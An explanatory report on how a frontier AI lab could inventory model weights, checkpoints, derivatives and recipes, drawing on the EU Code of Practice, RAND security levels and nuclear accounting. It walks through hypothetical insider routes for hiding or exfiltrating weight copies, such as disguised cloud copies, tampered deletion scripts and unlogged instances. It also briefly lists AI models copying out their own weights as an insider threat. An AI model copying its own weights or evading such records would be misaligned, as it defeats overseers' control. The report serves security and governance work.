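# What a frontier AI lab would have to inventory: checkpoints, derivatives, backups and reproducible recipes

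## Model weights and the purpose of an inventory

The weights of an AI model, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A frontier AI lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do, holds much of its most valuable work in very large files of weights. Its staff routinely store, copy and alter these files and load them onto chips. An inventory is the lab's record of the files, the location of each copy, and the means of rebuilding the model. Nuclear plants have long kept comparable accounts of plutonium and uranium. Their methods are the obvious ones to borrow, but most of the difficulty comes from one way in which weights differ from metal.

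### How training produces weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. Before training, a network's weights are useless. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples.

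This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the chips (GPUs or TPUs) that train and run models. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems and refuses some requests. Much of this second stage is fine-tuning, which further adjusts the same weights. The result is still a set of weights, the product of the data, the computing and the researchers' trial and error.

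RAND, an American research organisation that grades labs' protection of their weights on five security levels, chose to focus on guarding weights because of this concentration of value. Its 2024 report, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

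### Running a model without the lab

Using a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND names only two other things that someone with the weights needs: computing power for inference (running the trained model) and the model's architecture (the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into). RAND priced inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. At that price, the sum reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer it from how the weights are arranged.

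The software is generally no obstacle either. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a manual for a widely used programming library, shows how to load a stored model with a single line of code, though a lab's private model may need custom software.

A holder who runs the model independently also escapes the lab's supervision. Customers normally send requests to the lab's servers, where the lab can watch for misuse, block an answer or close an account. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo points out that the lab can do none of this with a copy running elsewhere, and that the holder can remove trained-in refusals by fine-tuning the model again.

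### How large the file is

A simple formula gives the size of a set of weights:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, calculates that the 176 billion parameters of the model BLOOM take up 352 gigabytes at 2 bytes each.

This report uses an invented lab as an example, and all the lab's figures are illustrative. Its main model has one trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, so the file is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Real models of this size exist outside their makers' control. SGLang's guide *Ling-2.5-1T* explains how to run one of them, which also has a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each and a licence that lets anyone use it. Two servers are enough to run it, though on some hardware the weights then fill most of the accelerators' memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page offers the full weights of a larger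 Chinese model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Kimi K3 also shows why the second term of the formula matters. Its makers store weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. If they stored every weight this way, the formula would give about 1.4 terabytes, less than the invented lab's file, even though Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights. An auditor therefore cannot identify the model in a file from the file's size alone.

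Two terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive and take a little under half an hour to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND treats the large size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice and stop. That seems right for traffic leaving a lab's network. Size helps less inside the network, where servers load the whole model many times a week and one more 2-terabyte transfer looks like the others.

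### What the inventory is for

The most basic use of an inventory is to establish who could run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that, under a treaty, monitoring a model's use works only if it covers every running instance. The paper therefore suggests confining the weights to a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify, including against insiders. A single unrecorded copy defeats this scheme because its holder can run the model without being monitored.

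Copies also leave labs for legitimate reasons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was running on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network. An OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. An inventory that covered only OpenAI's own servers would have omitted this working copy held by the US government.

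An inventory should also let a lab notice a missing or extra copy. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015), a good accounting system similarly helps nuclear operators deter and detect unauthorised removal, and after a theft it lets them identify what was taken. For a lab, that would mean knowing which version of a model was taken and whether it had any training to refuse harmful requests. A leaked prototype might call for a quite different response from a leaked flagship model.

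A lab also needs an inventory to keep promises about deletion and transfer. Suppose it promises to destroy its model, or to hand it to a government custodian and keep no copies. The lab can delete only the copies it can find, and without a list of what existed beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether it deleted all of them or only some.

All of this assumes that only a limited group has the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall weights after their public release, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. An inventory of copies would therefore serve no security purpose for a public model like Kimi K3.

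### A copy in an insider's hands

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the lab's systems, from contractors to senior management. The IAEA's examples of possible insiders at nuclear plants are similarly broad and include the facility manager, employees, contractors and temporary staff. It says malicious insiders are dangerous because they combine authorised access, knowledge of operations and time to act.

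Suppose the invented lab keeps its finished model in three storage sites. A storage engineer with permission to read the file copies it to a rarely checked part of the lab's cloud account, names the copy to look like old log data, and later moves it to a private drive. The morning after the copying, all three original files are still in place, their hashes (short codes computed from a file, which change if any bit of it changes) match the record, and customers notice nothing. Six months later the lab withdraws the model and deletes the three files. It tells the government in good faith that the model no longer exists, but the engineer still has a copy and runs it on two rented servers.

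Nothing was missing from the lab's own storage, so even the most careful check of it would not have raised an alarm. The problem is worse if the insider is the chief executive, who can order the extra copy openly, give it a plausible purpose such as disaster recovery, and instruct the people who keep the inventory to leave it out.

Nevo gives the example of a lab where 50 employees have full permission to read the weights, with an assumed 98% confidence in each that they would not steal them. If each person's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves an almost two-in-three chance of a leak. The result is sensitive to the assumed 98%, and at 99.9% confidence per person the risk falls to about 5%. Still, the risk grows with every person who can read the weights, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive could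 find 50 employees who merit even 98%.

In the best-known leak, Meta's Llama model spread across the internet in 2023. Nevo's understanding is that one person who had the weights simply published them. The episode confirms that one holder is enough to make a leak permanent. But it is little evidence of how often insiders would defeat a lab that was trying hard to stop them, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway.

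### Why no shortage shows up

A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original file in place and nothing missing for the lab to notice. Stealing nuclear material, by contrast, reduces the amount in the store, so measuring what remains can expose a false record.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) builds its accounting rules on that fact. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* defines an inventory difference, ID, as

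ID = (BI + A − R) − EI

where BI is the inventory at the start of a period, A the additions, R the removals, and EI the ending inventory that the operator physically determines. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90. If it measures 89.8, the inventory difference is 0.2 kilograms, and someone has to consider where 200 grams went.

In a plant that processes material in bulk, small inventory differences are normal because measurements are imprecise and residue sticks to pipes. The NRC therefore has operators compare the difference with its standard error. For the most sensitive material, the threshold is three times that error, combined with a minimum quantity in grams. A store that holds only countable items, such as sealed containers, should have a difference of exactly zero, and any other result is a serious problem. The NRC warns that even a difference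 of zero does not prove that nothing has been stolen.

Model weights are stored in files, which can be counted rather than weighed, but a count can still miss copies. Suppose a lab begins a month with 40 recorded copies of its model, makes 6 and deletes 4, so its record lists 42. Staff visit the 42 recorded locations, find 42 copies and report a difference of zero. However, an engineer has a forty-third copy that was never recorded, stored somewhere the staff didn't look, so it is missing from both the record and the count. This method would detect the theft of a drive holding a recorded copy, but it can detect an unrecorded copy only if staff also search places that the record doesn't list.

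Writers on AI governance have run into the same limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, but concedes that releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials, while technical knowledge can be copied without end. A 2023 study by Baker, cited in the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is more hopeful. Baker argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on things they can check, such as chips. Chips can be tracked like nuclear material because a chip that leaves a building is no longer there. Counting chips can limit where a large model runs,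 but it does not reveal how many copies of the weights exist.

### Artifacts, copies and recipes

A lab counting its models has three kinds of things to record. One is the artifact, a distinct set of model data. The invented lab's finished model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is one artifact. A compressed version at half a byte per parameter, about 0.5 terabytes, is another because its stored numbers differ, even though the two models behave much alike. A version the lab has fine-tuned for a customer is a third artifact.

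A copy is one instance of an artifact, either on a storage device or loaded in the memory of running machines. The 42 copies in the example might be 3 files in storage and 39 instances serving customers, all of the same artifact. The number of artifacts is how many different models could escape, while the number of copies is how many places they could escape from. A lab could catalogue its artifacts very well and still have only a vague idea of where the copies are.

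The recipe is the code, data, settings and know-how that would let someone with enough computing power train an equivalent model. RAND points out that an attacker who cannot steal the weights can still reproduce them, but would need all the computing, data and algorithms that training requires. Parts of a recipe are small. RAND observes that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head. If the invented lab destroyed all 42 copies, and the engineer's copy as well, it could still retrain the model as long as it had the recipe, the chips and the money.

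## Deciding what the inventory must cover

A lab first has to decide what belongs in the inventory. It could record only the models it sells, or every saved state from every experiment. It could record files on disks and ignore the copies running on accelerators. Every exclusion saves work, but it also gives an insider somewhere to keep a usable model without falsifying any entries. No public rule settles all of these choices, though a European code of practice and RAND's security levels come closest.

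### The registry in the European Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts completed in July 2025, offers these companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the duties. In an appendix on "unreleased model parameters", the code's safety and security chapter asks labs to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored", so that they can account for every stored copy. A lab may use another method if it achieves the same objective.

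The rule covers a model as "unreleased" as long as nobody can download its weights, even if millions of people use it through an app. The rule also makes no exception for copies held by other organizations, so OpenAI's registry would presumably need an entry for the government supercomputer that runs o3.

The registry falls short of its objective because it may list devices without listing the copies on them, and a lab has to record each copy to account for them all. The storage engineer in the earlier example hid a copy in a rarely checked part of the lab's cloud account. If the registry already listed that account as a place where the lab keeps weights, the theft would not make the registry any less accurate.

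Under the Code, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, access to tools or safeguards. When a lab assesses risk, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. This includes helpful-only models, which labs use for testing and have not trained to refuse harmful requests. A lab would find it hard to argue that its security duties exclude these models just because customers never see them.

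The definition of "insider threats" is broad too, covering senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks and AI models that copy out their own weights. The specific protections are narrower. Labs under the Code run background checks on people who could get access to the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, isolate running models, check training data for tampering and periodically test the integrity of personnel. These measures work better against a storage engineer than against a chief executive, who can choose the testers and appoint whoever keeps the registry. Regular reviews by independent outsiders would help more, but the Code calls for them only where a lab's own expertise is inadequate.

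A lab's security duties for a model last until its weights are publicly available for download or the lab has securely deleted them. The wording does not specify who has to make the weights available, so a thief who posts them online would also seem to end the duties. A sensible lab would still keep its records, since investigators would need them to work out which copy leaked.

The registry also stays inside the lab. Before it puts a model on the market, a lab must describe its security measures to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, but the Code does not require it to hand over the registry. The lab must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in full in the unofficial web edition *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), has a similar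 ten-year rule for old versions of a model's documentation. Neither rule mentions the registry. A lab could therefore overwrite its list of locations every week, and an auditor would have no record of where copies were last March.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the registry. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties behind the Code and, under the Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means.

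The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Office's powers: requesting documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For signatories, the Office will concentrate on whether they follow the Code, as the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

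So the AI Office could presumably ask Anthropic or OpenAI for its registry, which would be the lab's own account of where its weights are. The powers that Wilson Sonsini lists don't include searching the lab's storage, which could test that account.

Rules elsewhere are less specific on this point. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It does not require a registry of copies. Under the British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, also from 2025, developers should keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and track versions, but the code has no specific rule on counting copies of weights.

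### RAND's levels and the ratings of late 2026

RAND's scale, developed by Nevo and colleagues, grades a lab by the attackers it could probably stop. A lab at security level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals who make opportunistic attempts. SL3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 adds ordinary operations by the world's leading state hackers, and SL5 adds the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

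The rule most relevant to an inventory already applies at SL2: a lab must either prevent untracked copies of its weights or search for them regularly. The European Code has no equivalent duty to search. Its nearest provisions are alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or devices. Neither would have detected the storage engineer's first copy, because it stayed in an account that the lab managed. A regular search of that account might have found it.

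RAND also recommends that a lab gather all copies of its weights onto a small number of monitored systems, and treats this as a precondition for other controls. Access logs, hardened software and limits on who may copy protect only the systems that have them, so they do not protect a copy on some other machine. Centralisation also helps the inventory. If the invented lab allows weights only on 3 storage sites and 2 serving clusters, staff can treat weights found anywhere else as a violation without having to establish whether a researcher had a good reason for putting them there.

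In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the US National Security Council and has studied both labs' security. Rosen says they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" and are well short of what they would need to stop China.

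That objection is partly valid here, because an outsider without access cannot check whether a lab keeps a registry or how many untracked copies it has. A single overall grade would not show this either, because a lab might reach SL3 on network defence and still fail the SL2 rule on untracked copies.

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence about insiders, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. According to Faisal, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in its August 2026 risk report, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anthropic has also signed a Code that names senior management as a possible insider threat. An executive who controls both the weights and the people who record them would surely count as a sophisticated insider, so for now the definition covers more than the company believes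 it can withstand.

### Files, versions or capabilities

The inventory is more useful if it records each complete set of model files, with the component files listed underneath. Listing only individual files is simpler, because storage systems already count them, but a model with a trillion parameters normally comes as a set of smaller files. If the invented lab splits its 2-terabyte model into 400 files of 5 gigabytes, its three stored copies make 1,200 files, and that total is a poor guide to how many working models exist. An insider can also join the 400 files into one, or save them again in 250 pieces, and the result will match no file on the list.

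A device that holds only part of the set still needs an entry, because an engineer who moves ten files a day has the whole model after 40 days. The European Code's wording appears to cover partial copies, since a disk with a tenth of the weights is still a place "where model parameters are stored".

Managers and regulators are more likely to think in products or versions, which do not always correspond to distinct sets of weights. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Fable 5 has the broader set. By the Code's definition, these could be two versions of one model. A thief who copied either model's weights would get the same weights and none of the classifiers.

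If the same weights have two product names, an inventory organised by product name would list them twice. The lab could then announce that it had deleted every copy listed under one name while the same weights remained in storage under the other. Conversely, if the invented lab sold its full model and the compressed 0.5-terabyte version under a single name, the inventory would not separately list the compressed version, which is easier to carry away.

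Some models have no product name. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions" of models it does not intend to release. It uses one of these, called Model 2, internally for a good deal of coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A list of released models would omit it, although an insider might well prefer it to any model on sale.

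A third approach would organise the inventory by capability, for example by listing every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. This is closest to what governments worry about, but a lab cannot tell from a model's files what it can do. It has to run tests, and the European Commission's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If an entry had to wait for the results, every new model would be missing from the inventory for about a month.

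The best unit for the inventory is therefore the artifact, entered on the day the lab creates it. Product names and test results can be added later. Any set of weights in the lab's systems should then have an entry, whatever its name, and a missing entry needs explaining, which leaves the storage engineer with fewer excuses. No choice of unit would stop an executive from ordering staff to create a model without recording it.

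### Copies in memory

The Code's registry covers stored weights, and separate provisions cover weights in use. Under those provisions, a lab should decrypt weights only for legitimate purposes and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". This relies on hardware that keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip and proves which code runs inside. The invented lab's registry could therefore satisfy the text by listing the 3 stored copies and leaving out the 39 that serve customers.

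For an insider, a loaded copy of the weights is as good as a stored one. An engineer with full control of a serving machine may be able to write the weights from memory to a disk without touching the lab's three storage sites. The engineer might not even need to take the weights out of the lab. If nobody tracks running instances, the engineer could start a fortieth one on the lab's own accelerators, without the usual filters and logs, and use it as a private model.

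A list of individual loaded copies would be out of date within minutes. A lab might run 39 instances at noon and 55 in the evening. It is more practical to record, for each artifact, which machines may load it and how many instances they may run at once, and to keep an automatic log of starts and stops. Staff can then compare the log with what the machines are running.

People who can only send requests to a model do not hold a copy of it, so they do not belong in the inventory. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a borderline case. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was reachable for about two weeks without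 the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

Nobody took any weights, so a perfect inventory of copies would have stayed correct throughout. The contractors could still have done harm with the access they had, but Anthropic was able to end it by closing the route they used. It could not have done that with a copy on their own machines. A lab also needs a separate record of who can use its models, because finding no problem in one record doesn't rule out a problem in the other.

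### Whether to leave out weaker models

The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The comparison is between individual versions, so a lab might have to protect one version of a model and not another. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free, which is a good argument for the exemption. Now that models as large as Kimi K3 are public, many older private models may qualify.

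This exemption seems reasonable as a rule for security spending, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to record, because "inferior" has no fixed measure. A model might do worse than Kimi K3 on most tests but be better at designing proteins. A cautious lab would claim the exemption only for models that are worse at everything, while a less cautious one could claim it for other models by choosing tests on which they do worse.

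A weak model can also be a strong model whose training is unfinished. Suppose the invented lab's pre-training takes 100 days, and on day 80 the model is still slightly worse than the best public one. On a literal reading, the checkpoint saved that day is exempt. An insider who took it, along with the extra data needed to resume training, would need only 20 more days of computing to finish the model. Fine-tuning raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model that is exempt today may have a derivative next month that is not.

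The exemption is most dangerous when senior management misuses it, because the lab itself makes the comparison that decides what is exempt. Suppose an executive wants to keep a strong model off the books and labels it a failed experiment. An auditor could check that label by running the model if the inventory lists every artifact, but would have no reason to ask about the model if failed experiments are left out.

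The inventory still needs a cut-off, because nobody would track every toy network that a researcher trains in an afternoon. Size is a more objective test than capability, and the invented lab might leave out models with fewer than a billion parameters. But the cut-off should not apply to anything made from a larger model. An adapter, a small file of changes that turns a base model into a fine-tuned one, may take up only a few gigabytes, and a small model trained on a large model's answers can acquire much of the large model's skill.

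The lab can then decide how closely to guard and check each artifact based on its capability. The Code similarly lets labs phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow. The invented lab might search for stray copies of its strongest models every week and of its old ones twice a year.

### A sample entry

With these choices made, the entry for the invented lab's finished model might look like this. All the details are illustrative.

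| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | No. 17, the finished model |
| Product names | Two products, with the same weights and different filters |
| Parent | No. 9, the base model at the end of pre-training |
| Hash | One for the whole set and one for each of its 400 files |
| Size | 2 terabytes |
| Precision | 2 bytes per parameter |
| Safeguards | Trained to refuse harmful requests; filters are separate software |
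| Stored copies | 3, at sites A, B and C; an outside cloud company runs site C |
| Loaded copies | 39 at the last count; limit of 60, on clusters D and E only |
| Keys | One per storage site, in tamper-resistant hardware; two people must approve each use |
| Custodian | A named person who reports to a committee of the board |
| Checks | Weekly search for stray copies |
| Deletion date | None so far |

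The parent field links entries to one another. If No. 17 lists No. 9 as its parent and the inventory has no No. 9, somebody has deleted that entry or never made it. Consecutive numbers also reveal deleted entries, but not entries that were never made.

The safeguards field lists safeguards trained into the weights separately from those applied outside them, because only the trained-in safeguards are included in a stolen copy. After a leak, staff could check this field to see whether the stolen model had been trained to refuse requests. The entry for the helpful-only version would list "none" under safeguards in the weights.

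The inventory needs a field for keys because labs must encrypt weights in storage and in transit where appropriate under the Code. A thief can't use an encrypted copy without its key, so an entry that lists three locations but not the keys omits something a thief would need. When the lab deletes the model, the entry should stay in the inventory and record the date, method and witness for each copy's deletion. Removing the entry would destroy the evidence that the lab's security duty had ended.

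The custodian answers for the entry, and the choice of custodian matters most if the insider is an executive. Under the European Commission's Code, a lab's oversight arrangements count as adequate if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. A lab could apply the same separation to its inventory and have the custodian report to the board. A chief executive who wanted an unrecorded copy would then have to deceive or recruit the custodian instead of giving an order.

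A complete inventory is itself worth stealing because it lists where every copy is and who controls the keys. That is a reason to limit who can read it, but doing so leaves fewer people able to notice that a model they worked on last year is missing. The lab could partly solve this by letting researchers check whether an artifact has an entry without showing them where its copies are or who controls the keys.

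## Listing the checkpoints of a training run

The sample entry describes a finished model, but a lab that lists only finished models would leave out most of what a training run creates. Training software regularly saves the unfinished model's current state as a checkpoint, and a long run can produce thousands of them. Each checkpoint contains a model that someone could run, although the early ones perform poorly.

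### Why labs save unfinished models

Labs save checkpoints during training mainly because hardware breaks. Accelerators train a large model in lockstep, so one failure can stop the whole run and lose all progress since the last checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, covers 55 days in the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 504 GPUs in a cluster that the company helped operate. Training stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or about once every 56 hours, and about an hour of work was lost each time, on average.

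Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every half hour.

Engineers have to balance the time they spend saving against the work they lose in a failure. The standard formula for the best interval, T, is

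T = √(2δM)

where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. Solar Open's saves took about 18 seconds for most of the run, so the formula gives 45 minutes. The team actually saved about every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

If a save takes the hypothetical lab 30 seconds and a failure occurs every 60 hours, the best interval between saves is one hour. If a failure occurred every half hour, the best interval would be about five and a half minutes, and the lab would have 11 times as many checkpoints to list.

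Labs also save checkpoints to test them. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) is the technical report on Ling-1T, an earlier trillion-parameter model in the same series as Ling-2.5-1T. Ling-1T's developers built a system that tests checkpoints while training continues and returns results within hours. Each test loads the checkpoint across several servers, so the lab has another working copy during the test.

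A checkpoint can also be the starting point for more than one model. Ling's developers continued training one checkpoint in two ways to see which worked better. When training branches like this, the checkpoints form a tree instead of a single sequence.

The comparison concerned a fourth use, averaging. Labs usually end training by gradually lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Ling's developers kept the rate constant and averaged a series of checkpoints instead. An equal average of four checkpoints contains everything in the first, three-quarters of the changes between the first and second, half of the changes between the second and third, and a quarter of the changes between the third and fourth. Later changes count for less, as they would under a falling learning rate. In their comparison, averaging beat the usual method by an average of one to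 two points.

A model made by averaging checkpoints is a new artifact with several parents, so the inventory's parent field has to accept more than one number. Averaging also takes little compute, so an insider with a few late checkpoints could do it on ordinary processors without further training.

### What a checkpoint contains

A full checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state and some small records, such as the step number and the position in the training data. The optimizer is the part of the training program that calculates how to change each weight. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the directions in which training has pushed the weight) and one of their squares. At 4 bytes for the weight and 4 for each average, a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight.

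*FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering quickly from failures, uses the same 12 bytes per parameter to calculate the memory its snapshots need. Solar Open's saves were also close to this, at 1,295 gigabytes each, or about 12.7 bytes per parameter.

For the invented lab, a full checkpoint is therefore 12 terabytes, six times the size of the finished model. That size offers less protection than it seems to, because a thief who only wants to run the model can ignore the two averages, which leaves 4 terabytes, and round each weight to 2 bytes, which leaves 2 terabytes.

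No single machine holds all 12 terabytes, so each saves its own part. Solar Open's 60 training machines wrote about 20 gigabytes each on average. Each machine copied its data from GPU memory to a buffer in ordinary memory, then to shared storage. The machines reused these buffers for every save, so parts of the latest checkpoint probably stayed in memory until the next one replaced them.

If the invented lab trains on 2,000 machines, each checkpoint consists of 2,000 files of about 6 gigabytes each. Its inventory entry needs to list every file with its hash. Each machine can hash its own file in seconds, so the lab has no good technical reason to leave the hashes out.

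Newer systems make it harder to say what counts as one checkpoint. FFTrainer takes a snapshot at every training step and sends a second copy to a neighbouring machine's memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small "differential" checkpoints, which record only what has changed, in the memory of the same machine and its peers, and moves full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. A differential checkpoint is useless without the full one it builds on, so the inventory has to link the two.

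*LayerCheck* (2026) saves the fast-changing layers of a model more often than the slow-changing ones. After a crash, it assembles a checkpoint from the latest saved version of each layer, and training continues from there. A lab may therefore have no complete save from step 50,000 but still be able to build a good model from layers saved at steps 49,200, 49,700 and 50,000. The lab's inventory should list those layers as parts of a usable model, not as leftovers, even though they don't form a complete set of files from a single step.

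### How many checkpoints the lab keeps

The invented lab's pre-training takes 100 days, and the last 10 are a finishing stage on better data. In the first 90 days, the lab saves a checkpoint every hour, for a total of 90 × 24 = 2,160. At 12 terabytes each, they would fill about 26 petabytes (26,000 terabytes) if the lab kept them all.

Most labs wouldn't want to pay for that much storage, so they thin the checkpoints out. The table shows what would remain after day 90 under different policies. All the figures are illustrative.

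| Policy | Checkpoints left | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,160 | 25.9 petabytes |
| Keep every save from the last 2 days and one from each earlier day | 136 | 1.6 petabytes |
| The same, but keep only 2-byte weights for saves over 2 weeks old | 136 | 0.9 petabytes |
| Keep one a week and the last | 13 | 0.16 petabytes |

The third policy halves storage without reducing the number of models someone could steal and run, so storage use is a poor measure of how many models a lab has.

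Published intervals are close to the invented lab's. Ling-1T's developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, after cutting the time each save took from 269 seconds to 30. At that interval, a 90-day run would produce 2,700 checkpoints. The interval can change during a run, so an auditor can't rely on dividing the run's length by the usual interval to get the total. The Solar Open team's interval rose from 2.2 hours to 3.3 when it began training on longer texts, then fell to 1.4 in the last phase.

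Lablup recorded 523 checkpoint saves in the 55 days. Use of the shared storage grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes over that period, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. At 1,295 gigabytes each, 523 checkpoints would take up about 677 terabytes, which is more than the increase. The team must therefore have deleted something, but it seems to have kept most of its checkpoints.

Lablup got the figure of 523 by counting bursts of writing to the shared storage, using a threshold of 20 gigabytes per second, rather than from the training team's records. A lab could do the same and compare the number of bursts with the number of entries. If an engineer altered the training code to save a second set of checkpoints on the same storage, there would probably be more bursts than entries. The comparison would not detect an engineer who copied a checkpoint slowly the following week.

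Thinning also creates an opportunity to hide a checkpoint. Under the second policy in the table, the invented lab deletes 23 checkpoints a day, and nobody will witness each deletion. Whoever controls the script that deletes them and writes the log could have it move one checkpoint to another account and record a deletion. The lab can make this harder by putting different staff in charge of the storage system and having that system confirm each deletion independently. That check would still depend on no executive controlling both groups.

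### Reinforcement learning produces a version at every step

After pre-training, labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Often one group of machines generates the attempts while another does the training. The attempts should come from a recent version of the model, so the training machines keep sending new weights to the generating machines.

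*FlashNext-RL* (2026), a paper on the training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gives typical figures. After every step, the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to six inference engines, the programs that run the model, and each update takes 15 to 18 seconds. Larger models don't necessarily take longer. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updates in 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for existing software.

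Suppose the invented lab does 30 days of reinforcement learning with a step every ten minutes. It creates 4,320 versions of the model, twice the number it saved hourly in pre-training. If it sends each version to 20 engines, it also creates 86,400 copies.

Most of these copies exist only briefly. *When Shards Fly* (2026) studies a setup in which the engines pause while new weights overwrite the old ones, so each version disappears when the next arrives. But in the asynchronous mode of *WeightBridge* (2026), engines keep using older weights during a transfer, and some systems hold the incoming version in separate memory until it is complete. One machine may then contain two versions at once.

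With fabric-lib, the training GPUs write the weights directly into the inference GPUs' memory without any action by the receiving machines, so the lab has to log the transfer from the sending side. The software also shrinks each weight from 2 bytes to 1 during the transfer, so a hash of the received weights won't match a hash of the trainer's copy.

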